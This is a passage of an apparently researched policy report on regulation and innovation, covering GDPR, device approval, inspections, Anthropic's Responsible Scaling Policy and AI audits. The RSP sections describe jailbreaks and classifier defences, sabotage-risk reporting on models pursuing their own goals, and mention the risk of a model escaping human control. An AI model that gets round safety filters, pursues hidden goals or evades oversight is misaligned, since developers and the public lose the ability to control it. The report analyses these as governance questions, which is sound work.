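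The same researchers gathered more direct evidence in a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Developers who dislike the law may exaggerate its effects, but the survey also missed anyone who had already left the business. The GDPR very probably deprived users of some apps, though it is doubtful that they lost a third of them.

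Jia, Jin and Wagman studied investment in start-ups by comparing the change in Europe with the change in the US over the same period. In an invented example, monthly deals fall from 100 to 90 in Europe and rise from 100 to 110 in the US. The method uses the US change to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law, so the estimated effect is minus 20 deals a month. This removes the influence of permanent differences, such as America's larger supply of capital, but the effect of any other change that hit only one side in 2018 would remain in the estimate.

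The published version of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used data up to April 2019, almost a year after the law took effect. EU start-ups made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for start-ups that relied more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. An earlier version, with data only to September 2018, put the fall in weekly deals at 17.6%, so the size of the estimate depends a good deal on the data and period the researchers choose.

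The comparison can also count the same deals twice. If investors in the invented example moved ten deals from Europe to America, the method would show a loss of 20, although Europe lost only ten and the world lost none. Jia and colleagues found similar effects when they compared Europe with the rest of the world outside the US, so double counting is less likely to explain the whole result. Some of the investment may only have been postponed, because the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six. Fewer deals also don't necessarily mean less invention, although young companies that can't raise money are unlikely to build much.

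*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later added a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that don't. If something else had reduced investment in Europe in 2018, it should have affected both. The study found that in Europe's data-heavy industries, deals with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone. This is better evidence that the law mattered, though it concerns only part of the market.

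The GDPR reduced some companies' income as well as raising their costs. In the German survey, 38% of developers who earned money from advertising reported lower revenue under the law. SB 53 doesn't take away a source of income, so these results probably overstate how much a similar law would affect a frontier developer. They are more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which will apply to many ordinary businesses.

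Jia and his co-authors suggested that some investors held back because authorities in different EU countries might enforce the law differently. Uncertainty could affect frontier developers similarly, because they need billions of dollars from investors, who may hesitate if they can't tell whether a regulator will let a developer sell its next model.

### What a wait for approval costs and buys

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied how long companies in the US waited for approval of new medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed it. Stern roughly estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

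Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell meaningfully once the regulator published objective guidelines. Much of the delay for pioneers therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator wants, rather than from the time it takes to examine unfamiliar technology. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they could less easily afford the wait. Earlier studies of drugs instead found an advantage for companies that applied early, so requiring approval does not inevitably mean a long wait for pioneers.

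Stern's result complicates Broughel's advice to regulate only after understanding a problem. Where companies already need approval, a regulator that waits years to publish its standards puts the burden of its uncertainty on the first applicants. But officials can't write useful guidelines for a danger they don't understand, and a bad guideline might lead every later applicant to run the wrong test.

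Among the rules in these studies, device approval is the closest to a licence for frontier models. A delay of 7.2 months would probably hurt an AI developer much more than a device maker. If open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, as Townhall reported, others could catch up with a developer that had to wait an extra seven months to sell its model. The disadvantage would be smaller if its rivals needed a licence too. SB 53 doesn't require approval, so none of this applies to it.

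Grennan and Town asked whether the wait is worth it. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied stents, small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. In the US, the regulator required a large randomised trial. In Europe, a company could often get approval with laboratory tests or a small trial that had no control group. In an article for LSE, they compare the results:

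| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors | 11 | 39 |
| Devices with a published clinical trial | 85% | 20% of those sold only in the EU |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 for those sold only in the EU |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe almost a year before they arrived in the United States. On a simple count of products and launch dates, the stricter American rules had slowed innovation.

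Yet Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would have been better off with more testing. Stents varied a lot in quality, and without good evidence doctors could not tell which were best. In their model, the ideal trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required, and the benefit to Europe from more testing was 3% to 7%. With no testing, doctors would have used far fewer stents, because they wouldn't have trusted them. European patients also benefited from the American trials. If the US had lowered its standard to Europe's, European welfare would have fallen by 6.4%.

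The authors warn against applying these figures to other products. The benefit of waiting for a test depends on how much it reveals. A stent trial can measure how patients fare with the device, while a laboratory test of an AI model may miss how the model behaves once millions of people use it. Doctors also want to know which stent works best, so better evidence increases sales. A company that buys an AI model to answer customers' questions has less reason to pay for evidence that the model can't help a terrorist, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Demand from buyers alone is therefore unlikely to lead to enough testing for catastrophic risks, which strengthens the case for requiring it.

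Europe has since tightened its device rules, which Grennan and Town called a step in the right direction. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that approval now takes a median of about 19 to 22 months. A substantial part of that time is spent checking applications before the review begins and issuing certificates after it ends, and neither step gives doctors new information about the device. These figures come from a voluntary industry survey that no one has independently audited. If they are roughly right, the EU could shorten the wait without reducing the testing.

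### Inspections and the Porter hypothesis

Some safety enforcement seems to cost companies very little. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly selected and inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Because the selection was random, better management or a safer industry is unlikely to explain the drop in injuries.

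In testimony to a US House committee, Levine (2012) reported that inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or company survival. With 409 pairs of workplaces, they could have missed a small loss but would probably have detected a severe one.

This study has the strongest design of any described here, but it measured the effect of inspections rather than of the safety law itself, which both groups already had to obey. It also counted jobs and sales, not inventions. For AI, it is most relevant to audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which Illinois will require from 2028. Factory inspectors can look for well-known hazards such as an unguarded machine, but auditors of AI companies have much less experience of what causes harm, so an equally cheap audit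 might prevent less harm.

The Porter hypothesis, on which Abiri relied, is the stronger claim that good rules can increase innovation. A company that has to reduce its factory's pollution may discover that it was wasting materials, and invent a process that is cleaner and cheaper. Critics ask why its managers had not already looked for the savings. A defender can reply that managers have limited time and don't investigate everything.

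The evidence for a general effect is weak. Jia and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer, which found little sign that an industry's compliance costs were related to the number of patents it applied for. This counts against both the view that regulation usually spurs invention and the view that it usually stifles it. It isn't a decisive test of either view, because both well-designed and clumsy rules can have high compliance costs, and the hypothesis that regulation spurs invention concerns only well-designed ones. That hypothesis can't be disproved if its supporters decide which rules were well designed after seeing the results.

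Some labour laws seem to have encouraged invention. Aghion and colleagues describe research by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in US states that made it harder to dismiss workers. Employees may put more effort into a new idea if their employer can't use the threat of dismissal to keep most of the reward. But other economists who studied the same state laws found lower productivity and employment. A rule can therefore help innovation while making the economy worse off, or hinder innovation while making the economy better off.

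Rules can also change what companies invent. The French labour rules pushed companies towards inventions that replace workers, since a company that automates can grow without reaching 50 employees. A law that required strong evidence of safety before a launch might lead AI developers to spend more on understanding how their models work. Total research could fall while safety research rose, and a count of new models or patents would show only the fall. But if the law accepted a narrow set of tests, developers would have a reason to get better only at passing those tests, as in the story about Alice.

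### Why AI laws are harder to study

The French study covered 182,347 companies and the app study covered 4.1 million apps, but the main duties in SB 53 fall on a handful of developers. If one of them released fewer models in 2026 than in 2025, the cause might be the law, a failed training run or a shortage of chips. A study of so few developers can't average out the other causes the way a study of thousands of companies can.

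A good comparison group is also hard to find. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million escape most of the duties, but they have fewer customers and usually less money for computing power. Comparing large developers before and after Illinois's audits begin is no easier. The audits will start for all of them in the same year, leaving no similar company without an audit, and the direction of the technology can change completely within a year for reasons unrelated to Illinois.

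Researchers could learn more from the companies' internal schedules. If a developer had a model ready on 1 March, finished the required documents on 20 March and launched the next day, the law probably delayed the launch by about three weeks. If staff prepared the documents while engineers were still testing the model, the law may have caused no delay. Companies rarely have a reason to publish such schedules, although those that complain about a law could support their case by doing so.

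Launch dates in different places are another kind of evidence. When a company releases an AI product in the US and holds it back from the EU, differences in capital and talent can't explain the gap, because the same people built the product with the same money. But the company's explanation needs checking. A large AI company operating in Europe has to follow privacy and competition law as well as the AI Act, and a delay over personal data is evidence about the effects of the GDPR, not of safety rules. The company may also blame the law it most wants legislators to change.

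The company's next step helps show whether the delay achieved anything. European users get something for their wait if the company changes how the product handles personal data before releasing it, but not if it releases the same product after months of letters to a regulator. In both cases the product already existed, so the law delayed Europeans' access to it without preventing its invention. A law could prevent an invention by making European sales seem hopeless from the start, but that effect wouldn't appear in data on launch dates.

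### The suspension of June 2026

The US government suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 without needing an AI safety law. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it cited national security risks and used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Officials lifted the order within weeks, along with the reported limits on OpenAI.

The suspension was much shorter than the extra 7.2 months for pioneering medical devices, but it was disruptive in a different way. A business that has already built a product on a new model has to replace the model at once if access stops, while one still waiting for the new model can keep using the old one.

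Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation". They consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, the digital rights lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best", but they were writing about a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

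Stern's finding about guidelines suggests why regulatory discretion can slow innovation. A device maker that knows what evidence the regulator wants can collect it before applying. If officials decide what worries them only after an AI model is on sale, and settle the matter in private, the next developer learns little about how to avoid the same problem. But officials acting case by case can move faster than a legislature, which matters if a model is dangerous, and they can drop a mistaken restriction in weeks.

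The episode weakens the assumption that a country without an approval system has no approval delays, but it doesn't show that a formal system would have caused less delay overall. A licensing system might delay every frontier model for months, while the June restrictions affected two companies for a few weeks. A new safety law meant to replace such orders would also have to limit the government's emergency powers. Because SB 53 is a state law, it doesn't affect the Commerce Department's export powers, so a developer can comply fully with it and still have to switch off its newest model.

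## How safety policies have worked inside AI companies

A company's own safety policy can also delay a product, if the company follows it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is unusually well documented, because the company has published successive versions with reasons for the changes, and the man who led the latest rewrite has described how earlier versions affected daily work.

### How a threshold led to safeguards or a pause

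When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its models could do little more than chat. The company wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but might arise quickly. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3 that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

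The pause followed from this design. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the safety procedures.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included an exception from the start. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.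 In principle, every commitment therefore depended on what rivals did.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little risk of chemical or biological attack.

### What Karnofsky saw from the inside

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the policy did inside Anthropic. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with the evaluator METR (then ARC Evals), and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He pushed for the change for about a year, led the rewriting, and published his account on 24 February 2026, the day version 3 took effect. He is therefore defending his own work, and outsiders can't check most of what he says about pressure inside the company. His admissions of failure are easier to believe than his optimism about the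 new version, because they reflect badly on him and his employer.

Karnofsky counts protection against jailbreaks as a partial success. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers built filters, called classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. He says they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

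Besides building the filters, Anthropic's engineers had to fit them into every product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that sell Anthropic's models to run the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal that the leadership supported, some teams would not have done their part and the protection would have been weak. When someone later proposed relaxing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to a public report.

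This is good evidence that the policy changed what people did, but weaker evidence that the change made anyone safer. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the goal was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, a critic who had long argued with Anthropic's staff about the policy, replied to his post that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work. That delay would hardly matter to anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Habryka admitted that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

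Anthropic has since improved its methods for finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its goal of matching or beating the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them, using an automated system, in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and finding more jailbreaks doesn't show how many remain.

### Information security

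The results in information security were more mixed. The ASL-3 standard was meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them over a slow connection could give security staff time to notice the theft.

Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from the many small, "unsexy" repairs that protect a company against all kinds of attack. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). That fits his worry but doesn't prove the RSP was to blame, and Amodei said AI tools were uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry.

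Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a skilled engineer with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind an easier standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the limits on its network.

Anthropic met its ASL-3 security requirement partly by narrowing it. On 14 May 2025, according to its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that the ASL-3 safeguards took effect.

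### Requirements that nobody could meet

Two later thresholds caused the most trouble. One covered models that could substantially help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, and the other, models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Most people took the policy to mean that once Anthropic's models reached these thresholds, the company would have to protect their weights from state-backed thieves. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years.

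Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time. RAND, a research institute, has defined a level of security against the most capable attackers, which it says is "currently not possible" to achieve. Anthropic could have complied only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Karnofsky thought either would be a mistake while rivals carried on.

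The impossible target made planning worse. Staff could either pursue unlikely solutions that would probably waste money, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

It also put pressure on their judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would stop it from developing better models. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But people under such pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it, and Schuett wanted internal auditors to watch for this temptation.

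Anthropic had a lot of room for judgement when it determined, on 10 February 2026, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold.

For a model that crossed the threshold, the earlier policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was controlling the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. A company can easily take that precaution when in doubt, because a report takes little work. It can't pause for several years whenever it is in doubt, so a threshold that requires a long pause puts more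 pressure on the company's judgement of whether a model has crossed it.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's broader explanation for these problems is a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low but cannot yet convince most people that it is high. In 2023 he had imagined a single line between low and high risk, but he now thinks the gap may be vast.

By May 2025 Anthropic could not show that the risk of its models helping someone make a biological weapon was low, so it applied its safeguards. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, but that this doesn't prove a model would help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials are more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models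 are available by the time they finish.

The old policy required Anthropic to pause at the start of the grey zone, but other companies and governments were likely to join only at its end. Anthropic would have had to pause alone in between. Karnofsky expected rivals to treat this as an opportunity and the public to think the company was raising a false alarm.

This is a serious problem for his 2023 argument that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what would justify a pause. That agreement is much less useful if the tests seldom give a clear result.

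But the width of the grey zone matters only if someone has to prove that the risk is high. A regulator can instead put the burden of proof on the developer and block a launch unless the developer shows that the risk is low. Karnofsky acknowledges that he overestimated policymakers' appetite for assuming that AI is dangerous until proven safe. His argument is therefore a good one against a single company promising to stop when it can no longer show that the risk is low, but a much weaker one against a law that would make every company stop at that point.

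### What version 3 dropped and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the reason for revising the policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

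| | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied pause, with an exception if rivals were less careful | No general pause, but a promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for safety work | Higher levels mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of goals, which are not binding |
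| Reporting on risk | Mostly tied to particular models and thresholds | A Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months |

The Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

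Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 strengthened the outside check by letting the Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model now has to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need, but the weapon only has to be about as bad as COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to cross and the second makes it easier, so it isn't obvious whether the rule became stricter.

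### Whether the rewrite broke a promise

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy and says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the company had made a binding promise, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands, and urged him to hold Anthropic to the policy's thresholds. He had told them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, nearly all of them dismissed this. Anthropic did change the requirement as he predicted, and Karnofsky now shares his view of it.

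thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the new document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because Anthropic can change it at any time, he argues, readers have to rely mainly on trust.

Anthropic's staff give slightly different reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky gives design flaws as the main reason. If Kaplan's reason mattered more, outsiders should expect any commitment to last only until it becomes a serious disadvantage. If Karnofsky's did, the new commitments may last longer because staff chose them more carefully.

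Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release, this won't cause the alarm that a pause would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

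On the other hand, they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They compare three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something in return. They prefer the third option, but their verdict depends on how well Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its rivals respond.

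Williams and Freund's main remaining complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August even includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of the company's risk assessments. They suggest some cheap improvements, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

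Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some have added filters against biological weapons. The RSP therefore influenced what rivals wrote and, to a smaller extent, what they built. It is harder to tell whether rivals' thresholds have put the same pressure on staff. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with a model. Karnofsky doubts that such a policy would significantly slow any of them down. He expects a company that made its commitments only to look good to abandon them as soon as they become burdensome.

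### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer led to a pause. A test of this prediction came within nine months and concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Version 3.4 sets that threshold at double the normal rate of progress, provided that AI plausibly caused much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled if that much improvement happens in one year.

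In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted text of that section. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

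On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, and said its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Under the old policy, meeting this threshold would have required the security that Karnofsky thought impossible. Under the new one, Anthropic has to work on ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. As Karnofsky predicted, the company declared the threshold met once doing so no longer required that level of security. His critics can take this as proof that the threshold no longer restrains anyone. The share sale could also explain the declaration, because misleading investors can be illegal, while misleading the readers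 of a voluntary report usually isn't.

METR's review also shows how much outside checks still depend on the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the company did this because publishing the causes of the acceleration in AI development could help rivals speed up too.

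### Why Anthropic slowed down anyway

In late 2026 Anthropic delayed work on new models, though no rule clearly required it to. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. On 30 November it also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

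One promise in the policy might have applied. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. But Mathur reports that Amodei thinks only a few months often separate the leading American companies. On that view, Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacked clear evidence that no competitor was close.

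Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants. He said that no safety or security incident at Anthropic had prompted the training delay. Incidents elsewhere probably mattered, since his September essay had cited the attack on Hugging Face. Most likely, events changed the minds of Anthropic's leaders, and the RSP gave them staff and plans for using the extra time. Because the delay was their choice, they can also end it, and outsiders have no rule to hold them to.

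The episode also casts some doubt on Karnofsky's fear that a company slowing down alone would simply look deluded, because by November several rival chief executives had expressed support for a slower pace. But he had already said that a pause might become a good idea if the politics changed.

The training delay was small compared with the acceleration in development. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of a year at that pace would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

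### Which commitments changed behaviour

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he would get a better time by trying to beat his personal record than the world record. The work on jailbreaks supports this. Staff knew what they had to build, an officer followed up across departments, and a public report made it embarrassing to back away from the goal.

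The rules about dates and procedures came closer to box-ticking. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. This lapse was more serious because such tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Someone checking only dates would have missed it and caught the harmless delay. Anthropic's yearly outside compliance review still covers procedure, not outcomes.

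Goals that a company can achieve may fall short of what safety requires. Anthropic could meet every goal on its Roadmap and still release a model that its own recommendations for the industry would rule out. A reader who saw only the completed goals would then be more confident than the evidence warrants. The Risk Reports are supposed to prevent this by describing the gap, so readers depend heavily on those reports being candid.

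Judgement was distorted because the people who would suffer from a pause were asked to decide whether the conditions for one had been met. Making the penalty milder relieves that pressure, but so would giving the decision to someone else. Anthropic itself says third parties should ideally decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, unless comparisons with rivals' models play a major part in it.

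## When audits and certificates mislead

An outside auditor can judge a company's safety more freely than a manager whose product is waiting to launch. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Even an honest audit can mislead readers, who may assume it covered the whole business when it examined only a small part. A vague standard lets almost any company pass, and if nobody checks whether audits take place, some companies will skip them.

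An audit can make an AI product look safer or fairer than the evidence warrants, which Goodman and Tréhu call audit-washing in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue that current approaches to auditing AI can be "actively harmful". They think internal audits, which Schuett wants every frontier developer to have, easily turn into safety-washing. They prefer external audits, but only with credible standards, which they don't think the industry can write for itself.

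Audits of frontier developers are too new for anyone to know how often they mislead. The best evidence comes from older audits and safety reviews that someone later checked.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring and promotion software to have it independently audited each year for race and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that software will assess them. The auditor compares how often the software favours each group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. US discrimination law conventionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

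The city set no pass mark. Employers with ratios of 0.4 and 0.95 both comply with the law if they publish their figures. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under official guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. The law relies on publicity instead. Applicants can read an audit before deciding whether to apply, which should give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

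*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers couldn't conclude from these numbers that law-breaking was widespread. The law applies only if an employer relies entirely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets any of these conditions, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a published audit may use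 no such software, may think the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had withdrawn a report containing ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

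An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a bad ratio, because it is useful evidence for anyone suing over discrimination. A lawsuit can cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year. They couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they thought it unlikely that almost all the software was as fair as the published figures suggested.

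Even an employer that published its audit might know little about the software. Most employers rent it, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the training data or how the model works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same product in quite different ways and both call their work a bias audit.

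The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints. 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

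The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it did not use either. The 17 problems are not proven violations, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies had published something, so reviewing them could not catch an employer that was hiding its audit.

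The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is the clearest example of false security in the case, because one reason the city had no evidence was that most test callers couldn't get through. The students' difficulties suggest that few applicants saw an audit, so the audits probably misled officials more than job seekers. The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations. Enforcement may still become stricter, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and an early focus on decisions made by algorithms.

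A frontier developer has less room than a New York employer to decide that a law doesn't apply to it, because computing power and revenue are easier to establish than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. State AI laws are more like New York's in that they set no pass mark. They leave each developer to decide which abilities are too dangerous, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and get a clean audit. New York's auditors at least had an agreed number to calculate, while no comparable number exists for the risk that a model will escape human control.

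The city also kept no central register of audits. If auditors had to send every report straight to the regulator, an employer would find it much harder to hide an unfavorable one, but the regulator would still have to find out whether the reports were true.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator, the state's pollution board. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

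Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the board's help in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
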